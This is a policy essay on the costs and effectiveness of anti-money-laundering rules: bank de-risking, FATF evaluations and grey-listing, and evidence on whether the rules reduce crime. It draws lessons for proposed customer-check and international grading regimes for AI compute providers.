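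FinCEN has begun to collect its own figures on compliance costs. In September 2025 it proposed a survey of casinos, insurers, lenders and other financial firms that are not banks (Money Laundering News' *Deregulation on the Horizon for Non-Bank Financial Institutions* (2025)). By April 2026 it had narrowed the first round to money services businesses, which it would reach through their trade associations (Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026)). The survey is voluntary, and the Treasury says the answers may help it reduce the rules, so firms that find the rules expensive have the most reason to answer.

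The same caution applies to a survey by two fintech trade groups, CFES and AFC, in which nearly 40% of respondents reported spending more than $1 million a year on compliance staff.

FinCEN also says it saved "approximately $10 billion" through deregulation in 2025, O'Donoghue reports in *FinCEN says it saved $10 billion through ‘deregulatory action’*. Nobody can check this figure without a breakdown. Much of it probably comes from exempting American companies from reporting their owners, which helped ordinary businesses far more than banks.

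### How an honest customer becomes too expensive

Suppose a small money transmitter, which sends immigrants' wages to their families abroad, has an account that earns its bank $3,000 a year. The bank considers such businesses high-risk, so an employee spends 30 hours a year reviewing the account, at $60 an hour. The bank also thinks there is a one-in-5,000 chance each year that such a transmitter will involve it in a scandal and a $10 million fine.

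- review: 30 × $60 = $1,800
- expected penalty: $10 million ÷ 5,000 = $2,000
- result: $3,000 − $1,800 − $2,000 = −$800

The bank closes the account without any evidence against the owner. Suppose a more thorough investigation would cost another $2,000 and reduce the chance of a fine to one in 20,000. The expected penalty would fall by only $1,500, so the investigation would not pay for itself. The bank would keep a money transmitter that posed the same risk but earned it $30,000 a year.

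De-risking means dropping or refusing whole classes of customers or countries instead of judging them one by one. At least six of the 11 banks in GAO's study did not offer accounts to money services businesses. One bank representative said that such accounts generally earn too little to pay for the monitoring. A credit union kept these customers by charging them a monthly fee. Another bank decided not to open a branch near a college because monitoring its many international students would have been risky and expensive.

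British banks were closing more than 1,000 accounts a day in 2023, according to a Guardian report that IEA cites. IEA calls this commercially rational, given the size of the fines and the personal penalties for staff. The number alone does not show how many of these customers were honest.

### The retreat of correspondent banks

Large banks make a similar calculation about the foreign banks they serve. Daniel Schmand of the International Chamber of Commerce said in the mid-2010s that the average yearly cost of a correspondent relationship had risen from $40,000 to $75,000 (TXF's *Why are banks withdrawing from correspondent banking*). He didn't explain how he got these figures, but if they are right, a relationship that brought in $60,000 a year would have gone from a $20,000 profit to a $15,000 loss.

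The number of correspondent relationships fell by about 30% worldwide between 2011 and 2022, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023). Over the same period, the number of payments through these networks rose by 61%. The data come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a group of central banks. The committee counts any bank that sent or received at least one payment message in a year. It ended the yearly series with the 2022 data, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*.

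In the South Pacific, the number of relationships fell by about 60%, but that number is an imperfect measure of harm. Fiji lost 66% of its relationships without coming under significant pressure, partly because most of its banks belong to large foreign groups that can make payments through their own networks. Tonga lost a smaller share, 49%, but two small banks there lost their dollar accounts. The Reserve Bank of Australia found that all the region's countries had kept access to international payments, though the remaining services cost more.

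A World Bank survey in 2015 found that the Caribbean was the region worst affected by the loss of correspondent banking. That year Bank of America stopped serving Belize's largest bank, and by 2016 only two of the country's nine banks still had full correspondent services, according to the International Monetary Fund. K4D's *The Trend Of “De-Risking” In International Finance*, a review of the literature on small island states, reports that some banks there have only one correspondent in a major economy, or none.

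### Somali transmitters, charities and border towns

In the mid-2010s, Somalis abroad sent home an estimated $1.3 billion a year. Somalia had almost no working banks, so they relied on money transmitters, and the transmitters needed bank accounts in the countries where they collected the money. Merchants Bank of California handled most of the transfers from the United States. In February 2015, after its regulator ordered it to improve its controls, the bank closed the accounts of its Somali transmitters.

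Transmitters kept sending money after banks closed their accounts. All the Somali transmitters that GAO interviewed for a 2018 study said they had turned to channels outside the banking system, and some transmitters moved cash. Moving cash is more dangerous for the courier and harder for investigators to trace, so the closures may have made the AML system less effective.

Charities more often face delays than closed accounts. In *Financial Access for U.S. Nonprofits* (2017), Eckert, Guinane and Hall surveyed American nonprofits that work abroad. Two-thirds had trouble with their banks. The most common problem was a delayed wire transfer, which 37% reported, while about 6% had lost an account. A delay can still do serious harm when the money is for fuel or food in a war zone. Some organizations also moved money outside the banks, with 42% saying they sometimes carried cash.

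On the US side of the border with Mexico, many businesses handle cash for legitimate reasons, such as selling to Mexican shoppers. GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks in the region had limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers drew closer attention from regulators. Counties with more suspicious or cash-heavy activity were also more likely to lose bank branches. But branches were closing across the country as customers moved online, so AML rules explain only part of the loss.

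### What happened to exporters

*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on the harm to ordinary businesses. It covers exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey between 2011 and 2020. After American prosecutors fined the French bank BNP Paribas $8.9 billion in June 2014 for violating sanctions, large banks began dropping correspondent relationships faster.

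The researchers surveyed local banks about which relationships they had lost and when. They then compared exporters in towns where at least one bank had lost a correspondent with similar exporters in towns where none had yet. The matched sample contained 23,751 firms. In affected towns:

- the chance that a firm exported was 3.8 percentage points lower at first and 35.2 points lower after four years
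- export revenue was 53% lower after two years
- the number of employees was 3.3% lower within a year and 11.8% lower after four years

Firms sold more at home, but not enough to replace the lost exports. *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), a newspaper article by Borchert and De Haas reprinted by IPP Media, reports later results that compare firms by their main bank. Export revenue was 57% lower after four years, and the chance of exporting was 19.8 percentage points lower. Small and young firms suffered most because they found it hardest to switch banks. The latest version, *Broken Relationships* by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, adds that some firms went out of business.

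Correspondent banks did not choose at random whom to drop, so the affected firms might have declined anyway. The main method showed no sign of this in the years before the loss. A second method showed that exports in affected towns had been doing slightly better beforehand, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The finding that the banks' withdrawal hurt trade is well supported, since the later version of the paper reports the same effect in countries' exports of individual products.

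AML rules can also affect lending in ways other than de-risking. Slutzky's *Drug Money and Bank Lending* studies a Colombian AML policy that reduced bank deposits in areas with heavy drug trafficking. Banks that relied on those deposits lent less elsewhere, and small firms that borrowed from them invested and sold less. The policy caused this harm by achieving its purpose of keeping drug money out of banks.

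### Other reasons for leaving

Borchert and colleagues also asked 91 banks in 28 economies why correspondents had withdrawn. The most common main reason, given by 37%, was that the business did not justify the cost of the extra customer checks. Another 32% cited stricter enforcement of AML rules, and only 3% cited weaker demand from their own customers. These answers come from the banks that lost service, which have little reason to mention their own weak controls.

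Some of the risk that led banks to withdraw was real. Rice, von Peter and Boar found in a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements that correspondent banks withdrew faster from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. The American banks that stopped serving Danske's Estonian branch were right to do so, yet their exits would appear in the data as lost relationships.

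Sanctions are another cause of de-risking, especially since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A correspondent bank that cannot tell whether a shipment will end up in Russia may prefer to end the relationship. Uzbekistan's trade with Russia rose by about 40% between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, according to GTR's *The new iron curtain*. An official at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development told GTR that de-risking had hit banks in Armenia hard in those two years, and that Central Asia was much more affected than the Caucasus.

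The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (April 2023) named profitability as the main reason for de-risking, ahead of factors such as reputation, sanctions and unclear rules. But compliance costs reduce profit, so a regulator can make a customer unprofitable for a bank even if the customer's business hasn't changed. The strategy found that small money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places and foreign banks with few transactions were the most affected. It recommended more consistent supervision and, where possible, longer notice before a bank closes an account.

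### Attempts to keep accounts open

In February 2025 the FATF revised its first recommendation to emphasize "proportionate" measures and to have countries allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. That June it published guidance on applying the rules without shutting out people with few documents. These changes can lower the cost of a review if national examiners accept the simpler checks.

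The United States has focused on why banks refuse customers. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to find banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, and to stop criticizing banks for "reputation risk". In December the OCC reported preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted service to some lawful industries, such as oil and gas or firearms.

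This policy offers little to a money transmitter whose account loses the bank $800 a year, because the bank objects to the loss rather than to the business itself. FinCEN has proposed confirming that banks may ask some owners about their immigration status, which could even make some accounts harder to get.

### Who would lose access to compute

Suppose a compute rule requires a closer check of every customer in a country on an official high-risk list. The check costs the provider $20,000 a year, and the expected penalty is $5,000 per customer. The provider keeps 20% of the bill as profit before these costs, and charges $2.50 per chip-hour. Three customers each rent H100s for 30 days in the year:

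| Customer | Bill | Profit before checks | Result after checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory with 16 chips | $28,800 | $5,760 | −$19,240 |
| Start-up with 200 chips | $360,000 | $72,000 | $47,000 |
| Company with 1,000 chips | $1.8 million | $360,000 | $335,000 |

The provider would turn away any customer whose bill was below $125,000, the price of about 69 chips for a month. It would keep the largest customer, the only one of the three above the November 2026 export threshold of about 758 H100s. The rule would therefore do the most harm to customers with the least computing power.

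A university is also hard to check. It may have no owners in the usual sense, and hundreds of students and visiting researchers may share its account. It looks somewhat like a reseller to a provider, which might refuse it for the same reason the bank avoided the college town.

AI companies already refuse some customers as a class. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic did this for policy reasons rather than because of the cost of checks, but honest subsidiaries still lose service.

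Customers who are refused service may turn to suppliers that American officials cannot observe, a risk Egan and Heim raised about a blanket ban. Some may not find another supplier, because a few companies own most of the world's AI chips. A provider could also refuse to serve a rival AI developer and blame the compliance rules.

### Five countries to watch

The export rule of November 2026 newly requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so such effects can be observed there from the start. The rule is too new to have produced evidence of harm. Exporters that use the exemption for American-headquartered companies must file reports. The Commerce Department will take comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

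An American-owned data center in Malaysia can receive chips under the exemption, while one owned by a local firm has to wait for a license. Local start-ups may then rent from the American-owned one, so they would still have chips but fewer providers to choose from. This would resemble what Agca and colleagues found in banking, where large banks grew as small ones shrank.

To find out, researchers would need rental prices and customer numbers from before the rule, and some of those data may soon be hard to recover. The Commerce Department could help by publishing how many licenses it grants and refuses in each country, how long decisions take, and how large the applicants are. Decision times matter because a long wait could ruin a small data center even if the department eventually approved its license.

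### Safeguards for refused customers

Each of the main safeguards changes a different part of the calculation. The table uses assumed savings to show how each would affect the money transmitter whose account loses $800 a year.

| Safeguard | Change | Result for the bank | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to reasons and an appeal | None to the bank's costs | −$800 | The account still loses money |
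| Safe harbor for a bank that follows set steps | Expected penalty falls from $2,000 to $200 | $1,000 | The bank may do the steps and nothing else |
| Lighter checks for small customers | Review falls from $1,800 to $600 | $400 | A large customer can pose as many small ones |
| Shared verification | Review falls from $1,800 to $800 | $200 | One mistake reaches every firm |

A right to know the reasons for a refusal helps customers whom a firm refuses by mistake. British banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account opened since April 28, 2026, with exceptions such as suspected serious crime. The right would matter more in computing, where the provider may compete with the customer. A customer could appeal to the government office that receives the reports, and the office could see confidential evidence and order the provider to reconsider.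 It should answer within days, because a start-up without chips may run out of money in months.

A safe harbor would protect a provider that made the required checks and was deceived anyway. It should not cover a provider that ignored an obvious mismatch, such as a small laboratory suddenly asking for 5,000 chips. Banks' experience suggests that examiners would have to respect the safe harbor, or providers would keep doing more than it requires.

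Lighter checks are the simplest way to help universities and small firms. Below the export threshold, a provider could confirm that the customer exists and screen its name. It could also compare the customer's directors and payment details with those of other customers, in case a large developer is posing as many small ones.

Shared verification spreads the cost of one investigation over several providers. Borchert and De Haas recommend standard identifiers for companies and central databases in which correspondent banks could confirm that another bank's customers are legitimate. Such projects are hard to organize. In 2020, South Pacific central banks began investigating a shared regional system for electronic customer checks, but in June 2022 they decided to prioritize national systems, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia.

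Compute providers would have fewer customers to verify than banks do, and universities are easy to identify. The government could pay an independent checker to verify each university once and issue a certificate that every provider accepts. Verifying 500 universities at $20,000 each would cost $10 million. The certificate would cover the institution but not all its users, so the university would still have to know who was running its largest jobs.

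A compute law should also make providers report how many customers they refuse, the country and approximate size of each, and the reason for the refusal. American regulators do not routinely collect such figures from banks, which is why much of the evidence on de-risking comes from surveys and from lawsuits over individual accounts.

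## Getting other countries to apply the same rules

A customer that an American compute provider turns away can try one in another country. Banking has the same problem, and governments rely on the FATF to deal with it. No treaty gives the FATF power over its members, and it cannot fine a government or take one to court. Yet more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its 40 Recommendations, according to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*.

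The FATF gets results by having governments grade one another, publishing the grades, and naming the countries that do worst. Most of the punishment then comes from banks and investors. The FATF named 23 countries and territories on its first blacklist, in 2000 and 2001, and had removed all of them by October 2006. Nauru, a Pacific island that had licensed hundreds of shell banks, got off the list after abolishing them.

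### How countries grade one another

The FATF calls its inspections mutual evaluations. FATF (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. **Preparation.** At least seven months before the visit, the country sends information about its laws and risks. Other governments report how well it cooperates with their investigations. The FATF appoints five or six assessors, mostly officials from other members, who decide which areas need the closest look.
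2. **Grading the law.** The assessors grade the country's laws against the 40 Recommendations as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. In the current round they re-examine only the Recommendations where the law or the standard has changed.
3. **Grading the effect.** During the visit, the assessors meet officials and businesses to judge how far the country achieves 11 outcomes, such as making good use of financial intelligence. The grades are high, substantial, moderate and low. A country with an excellent law against laundering can still get a low grade if it convicts nobody.
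4. **Plenary.** Reviewers from other countries check the draft, and the members discuss and adopt it at one of their regular meetings. After another check for consistency, the FATF publishes it.
5. **Follow-up.** The country has three years to carry out a list of key actions. A country with good grades then reports on its own progress. One with weaker grades goes into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other countries check its claims.
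6. **Referral.** A country with very poor grades goes to a review group, which usually gives it a year to improve. If it still has serious gaps, the FATF agrees on an action plan with its government and puts it on the grey list, the public list of countries under increased monitoring. A country that refuses to commit to a plan, or makes too little progress, can end up on the black list. The FATF then asks other countries to check dealings with it more closely or to take countermeasures against it.

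To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and pass another visit, which normally lasts two days.

### The American report card

Assessors visited the United States from March 9 to 27, 2026. The members adopted the report in October, and the FATF published it on December 1. Pycraft reports that the country did well on financial intelligence, law enforcement, bank supervision, asset recovery and sanctions. It got low grades on two outcomes, company ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. The second grade was low because American lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies still have no comprehensive AML duties.

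The FATF mostly decides by counting grades what happens to a country next. The American results were bad enough for enhanced follow-up but far from the level that leads to a listing review:

| | United States | Enough for enhanced follow-up | Enough for a listing review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations below "largely compliant" | 10 of 40 | 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 |
| Outcomes graded moderate or low | 2 of 11 | 6 moderate, or 1 low | 9, at least 2 of them low |
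| Outcomes graded low | 2 of 11 | 1 | 6 |

A country can also face a listing review if it falls short on three of six core Recommendations, which cover things like checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.

On November 6, more than three weeks before the report was published, the Treasury announced that the FATF had recognized the effectiveness of the American system. After publication, the trade press stressed the failures. Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*, wrote that the country was falling short. PYMNTS (2026), in *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps*, also led with the gaps but described the rest of the system as mature and highly capable.

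The Treasury has a point, since the United States got high or substantial grades on nine of the 11 outcomes. But the two low grades matter disproportionately, because weak rules for lawyers and company formation make good banks less effective. A launderer who can hire a lawyer to set up an anonymous company looks to the bank like an ordinary business customer.

The report recommends that the United States end the exemption that keeps Americans out of the ownership register. FinCEN made that exemption permanent in August. If the United States has done nothing after three years, the FATF will take further measures, which can include publicly raising concerns (FATF 2022), but a government that has already decided to keep the exemption can probably tolerate that.

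### Who is on the lists

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June. On October 30 the FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries FinCEN's notice to American banks, mentions no additions. That leaves 18 on the grey list:

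- **Africa:** Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam
- **The Middle East:** Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen
- **The Americas:** Bolivia, the British Virgin Islands, Haiti and Venezuela
- **Europe:** Bosnia and Herzegovina

*FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports that the FATF also put Vietnam on notice for slow reform.

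The black list still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF wants countermeasures against the first two and closer checks on dealings with Myanmar.

### What a listing costs

The grey list carries no official penalty, but FinCEN tells American banks to take the lists into account. The European Union generally copies grey-listed countries onto its own high-risk list, which obliges European banks to check customers and payments linked to those countries more closely. Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing harms a country.

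The highest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for. They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion.

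Studies of payments and bank flows have found much smaller effects, or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used about a decade of records from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017) examined cross-border bank flows for 126 countries between 1996 and 2014 and found no general effect of FATF listing.

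These results can be reconciled. The SWIFT study counted payments regardless of size. If a foreign company cancels a $50 million factory, capital inflows fall sharply but the number of payments hardly changes. Its 126 countries also included rich ones and offshore centers, where some customers may not mind a bad reputation or may even want secrecy. Kida and Paetzold looked only at poorer countries, which investors leave more readily.

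The 7.6% may also be too high, because countries are often added to the list during a war or a political crisis, when investors would be leaving anyway. Control variables can't fully separate the effect of the crisis from the effect of being listed.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) compared when countries passed laws against financing terrorism. She found that countries listed by the FATF were more likely to pass laws that met its standard. She also found that banks lent less across borders to listed countries, and traced in a case study of Thailand how the listing put pressure on the government. In her account, the FATF supplies information about risk, and banks and investors enforce the standard by acting on it.

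If Morse is right, a listing can work even when its measured cost is small, because a government that expects to lose investment may reform before much of it leaves. But her evidence is mainly about whether governments pass laws, and a government can pass laws that meet the FATF's standards much faster than it can train investigators.

### Poor countries on the list, rich ones off it

None of the 18 grey-listed countries and territories is a member of FATF, whose members are mostly rich countries and large emerging economies. Critics say that the members grey-list weak outsiders and spare themselves. The United States has twice received a low grade on company ownership without being grey-listed, while the British Virgin Islands, a small territory known for its shell companies, is on the grey list.

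The FATF can answer that it judges each country's whole system and that the American one is strong in most respects. It has also listed members, including Türkiye from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025. But a low grade on ownership counts the same for a small territory as for the United States, which has tens of millions of companies and where a failure does far more damage abroad. Rich countries can also afford the specialist staff and statistics that help earn good grades.

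In October 2024 the FATF changed which of the countries with very poor grades it reviews first. According to FATF (2024), priority goes to:

- FATF members
- high-income countries, unless their financial sector has two or fewer banks
- countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits

Countries that the United Nations classes as least developed get no such priority unless the FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk. If the FATF does review such a country, the country can have two years to improve instead of one. The FATF expects the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries that it lists in the current round. Its then president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, told AML Intelligence that the FATF was "raising the bar for the membership" and that a member meeting the criteria would enter the process automatically.

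The reform spares some poor countries a penalty they could do little to avoid. It does not address the complaint about large members, because the new priorities apply only to countries whose grades are already bad enough for a review. The United States would not have faced a review under either the old rules or the new ones.

### Whether this could work for compute

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization, modeled partly on the FATF, that would certify countries' oversight of AI. Governments could refuse to export chips to uncertified countries or to import products made with AI from them. Governments would then impose the penalty themselves, whereas the FATF leaves most of it to banks.

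The FATF's method depends on a shared standard, on governments willing to inspect one another, and on businesses that react to the results.

No shared standard for compute exists yet, but a few countries could write one. The FATF started with 16 members, who produced the first 40 Recommendations within a year. In 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of Oxford University found that the large cloud companies had data centers with AI chips in only about 30 countries. An agreement among ten of those countries could cover most of the capacity outside China.

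Peer review would be harder for compute than for money laundering. FATF assessors look at case statistics and talk to banks. Compute assessors would need to check whether a provider's reports match its logs, and from the logs they might learn about a company's next model or a military project. The national supervisor could instead recalculate the totals while foreign assessors watch the process without seeing customers' names.

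The countries reviewing each other would also have very unequal shares of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers it identified and China 15%, though its data covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. Most other countries would be grading the US government while depending on it for chips.

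**Someone has to act on the grades.** Banks do, partly because their regulators expect it and partly because ending business with a small country costs them little. Chip companies wouldn't have these reasons to turn down a sale, but the US government already decides who gets a license for advanced chips. It could approve exports faster to countries with good grades. That would be a strong incentive for a country like Malaysia, which wants more data centers and has to import the chips.

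This incentive has no effect on the United States, and little on China, which already faces export controls and makes some chips of its own. Other governments would also suspect that the grades served American trade policy. Under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, allies such as Poland faced tighter limits on chips than other allies did, and complained. To be credible, the grades would have to come from a group that the United States could not overrule, and Washington would have to promise to follow them even when they were inconvenient. Its response to the FATF on company ownership suggests that it might not keep such a promise.

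Rivalry between the United States and China is the largest obstacle. Both belong to the FATF, which shows that rivals can inspect each other when they share a goal, in this case catching thieves and fraudsters. But the compute rule now in force in the United States exists largely to keep computing power from Chinese companies, so China has no reason to help enforce it.

The FATF also needs consensus to list a country. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, and confirmed in June 2026 that the suspension still stands. Yet Russia is on neither list. A compute body with China as a member would probably never list China or its friends, but a body without China would leave out the country with the second-largest computing capacity.

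Starting with a small group of countries without China is more realistic. The group could keep its standard free of rules aimed at particular countries, so that China could join later or adopt parts of the standard. The two governments might first agree to prevent something neither wants, such as a terrorist group renting chips to design a pathogen.

### What a first version could grade

The first round of assessments should cover a few duties that assessors can check without judging AI models. It should grade the effects of the rules from the start, so that governments do not treat the standard as a checklist, as many did with the FATF's standard.

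| Duty | Law on the books | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify large customers | Providers must verify the customer and its parent company | Assessors pick 20 customers and see whether the files hold up |
| Report large use | Providers must report above an agreed threshold | The supervisor recalculates a sample of totals from billing logs |
| Control resellers | Resellers have the same duties as other providers | A test company tries to rent through one under a false description |
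| Answer other governments | The supervisor may share usage totals with foreign counterparts | Days taken to answer the last ten requests |
| Supervise | One office has the power to inspect and penalize | Number of inspections, and what changed after them |

The last two duties matter most for a training run that moves between countries. If a developer does half of a run in Japan and half in Norway, neither country's supervisor can see the whole run unless the other is allowed to answer its questions. Neither country currently has a law requiring providers to collect the totals.

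The FATF's timetable is too slow for overseeing AI compute. It evaluates each member about every six years and then allows three more to fix any shortcomings. If training keeps getting more efficient by a factor of six a year, a country that took three years to update its threshold would be using a number 216 times too high. A compute body could review each country's written laws every year and visit each country every two years. With ten members, that means five visits a year, fewer than the six to nine evaluations that the FATF's members normally discuss in a year.

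The first grades should be public but carry no penalty, since nobody has tested the standard and some poor grades would result from flaws in it. From the second round, a country with good grades could get faster chip licenses. A country with poor grades should first face closer checks on its largest data centers. A general cutoff from chips would also harm its universities and start-ups, much as the withdrawal of correspondent banks harmed exporters who had done nothing wrong.

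## Measuring whether the rules stop anything

A country can earn good ratings from the FATF and still have as much crime as before. Proposals for compute rules seldom consider this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs and calls customer checks on compute a "natural extension of its success in finance". Its main example of that success is FinCEN's $1.3 billion penalty against TD Bank. The penalty shows that the US punishes failures, but also that a large bank left most of its transactions unmonitored for six years.

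If anti-money-laundering rules work, there should be less crime than there would be without them, or at least less criminal money in banks. Most attempts to test this start with the money governments seize.

### How much criminal money governments seize

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world's GDP. According to interest.co.nz, it also estimated that authorities intercept 0.2% of laundered money, which would be roughly $3 billion a year. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries confiscated about €1.2 billion a year out of €110 billion in criminal proceeds, or 1.1%. In 2023 it still put the share below 2%.

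The best-known estimate comes from Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, in *The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes his figures, which work out as follows:

- criminal money that authorities recover: about $3 billion a year
- criminal money generated: about $3 trillion a year
- share recovered: $3 billion ÷ $3 trillion = 0.1%
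- compliance costs: about $300 billion a year
- cost per dollar recovered: $300 billion ÷ $3 billion = $100

The $3 trillion figure is the weakest input, because nobody can observe what criminals earn. But even if criminals made only $1 trillion, authorities would still recover just 0.3% of it.

The cost ratio is less certain because industry-wide estimates of compliance costs are unreliable. If the true cost were $100 billion, each recovered dollar would cost $33. Pol warns that the data are "poorly validated" and that his findings cannot be definitive. In other work, he used countries' own estimates of criminal proceeds to calculate interception rates of between 0.1% and 3.3% (ACC Docket's *"Almost Completely Ineffective" Money Laundering Regulations*).

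Authorities do much better when a victim complains quickly. FinCEN runs a program that asks foreign counterparts to freeze stolen money before it moves on. In fiscal 2025, victims and investigators reported $362.6 million in stolen money to the program. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million, or 26% of the amount reported. In these cases somebody knew about the crime and where the money had gone, which is rarely true of drug money.

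### What a seizure rate leaves out

Rules can deter a lot of money laundering even when the seizure rate is low. Suppose criminals would launder $10 billion a year through a country's banks without any rules. If the rules deter nobody and police seize $20 million, the seizure rate is 0.2%. If the rules deter $4 billion of laundering and police seize $12 million of the remaining $6 billion, the rate is also 0.2%.

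The rate can also overstate the effect of AML rules, because it includes criminal money that police seize without any help from a bank, such as $500,000 found in the trunk of a car.

Laundering fees might be better evidence, because a fee works like a tax on crime. A dealer who launders $1 million keeps $950,000 at a 5% fee but only $850,000 at 15%. In *No Country for Dirty Money?*, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) argue that AML rules push criminals into more complex and costly methods, but they give no data on fees.

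Most of what is known about fees comes from investigators. American officials have said that Chinese laundering networks charge Mexican cartels as little as 1% or 2%, much less than older networks did. The networks can charge so little because they also profit from selling the cartels' dollars to Chinese customers who want to get around China's limits on moving money abroad, so the low fees don't necessarily mean that banks have become easier to fool.

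Defenders of the rules also point out that bank records help convict people of other crimes. In fiscal 2025 the FBI arrested 5,957 people tied to BSA reports, and courts convicted 2,795 such people. But, as with the IRS's figures, a linked report may have made no difference to the case.

### A problem of unknown size

In *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?*, Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) think existing data cannot show whether AML rules have reduced money laundering or the harms they are meant to prevent, because they find no credible estimate of most of those harms or of how much money criminals launder, either worldwide or in any one country.

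The most common estimate is that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world GDP. El Khoury (2026), an IMF lawyer, writes in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a review of a book on laundering, that the problem has stayed broadly consistent with this range despite decades of effort. That is weak evidence that the rules failed, because the range goes back to a 1998 IMF estimate and is so wide that laundering could have fallen from 4.5% of GDP to 2.5% without leaving it.

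Experts who discussed how to better estimate money laundering in Britain suggested that the total amount laundered may be impossible to measure (Joffe Trust's *Measuring the scale of UK money laundering* (2026)). They also thought that anyone making a new estimate should first decide what it is for. For example, a finance minister deciding how many investigators to hire may need to know only which kinds of business launderers use most.

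### Comparing places instead of totals

Economists can avoid the missing total by comparing places where the rules became stricter with similar places where they did not.

The FATF evaluates countries in an order that depends mainly on the order in the previous round, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years after an evaluation. Fracassi and colleagues used this timing to measure the rules' effects. They matched each evaluated country with five similar ones that were not under evaluation, and followed them for four years. Detected laundering cases rose by 31% in the evaluated countries relative to the others, but drug prices, overdoses, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change.

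Part of the 31% increase may come from how governments label cases. The FATF looks at case statistics, so a government under review has a reason to record more cases as laundering. Even if seizures also rose by 31%, a seizure rate of 0.2% would become only 0.26%.

The researchers warn against reading the other result as proof of failure. Crime statistics are noisy, and four years may be too short. Stricter rules can also deter some crimes while leading police to find more of the others, so the recorded number stays the same. And if criminals move to a country with weaker rules, crime may fall in the stricter country without falling overall.

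Colombia provides the clearest evidence that a rule can keep criminal money out of banks. In 2008, the country required banks to set up systems to manage laundering risk. Slutzky and his co-authors used earlier cocaine seizures to measure each municipality's exposure to the drug trade, and compared bank deposits before and after the rule. Deposit growth after the rule was 1.2 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure, a drop of about 12% from its earlier average.

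The fall became noticeable only after 18 months, when prosecutors began receiving many more laundering cases. This suggests that enforcement mattered more than the text of the rule. Among the small firms that lost credit, one standard deviation more exposure through their banks was associated with a 9.3% larger decline in sales.

None of this shows that Colombians sold less cocaine. The UN estimated Colombia's production at 1,379 metric tons in 2017, up 31% from 2016. The traffickers may have kept their money in cash or put it into businesses.

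*Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2024) reports signs of such a shift across borders. After Caribbean havens tightened their rules on laundering through financial firms, business activity rose in American counties with financial links to those havens. The increase was larger among small firms, in industries at high risk of laundering, and in areas with heavy drug trafficking. The researchers concluded that launderers were setting up front companies in the United States, like the car wash that mixes drug money with its takings.

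This makes it harder to interpret what happened when the US enforced its own rules more strictly. Besides the growth in small businesses, jobs and wages, Agca and colleagues found that real estate prices rose in the counties most exposed to laundering. Honest firms may have done better with less dirty money around. But the figures would look similar if launderers had given up on banks and bought shops and houses instead.

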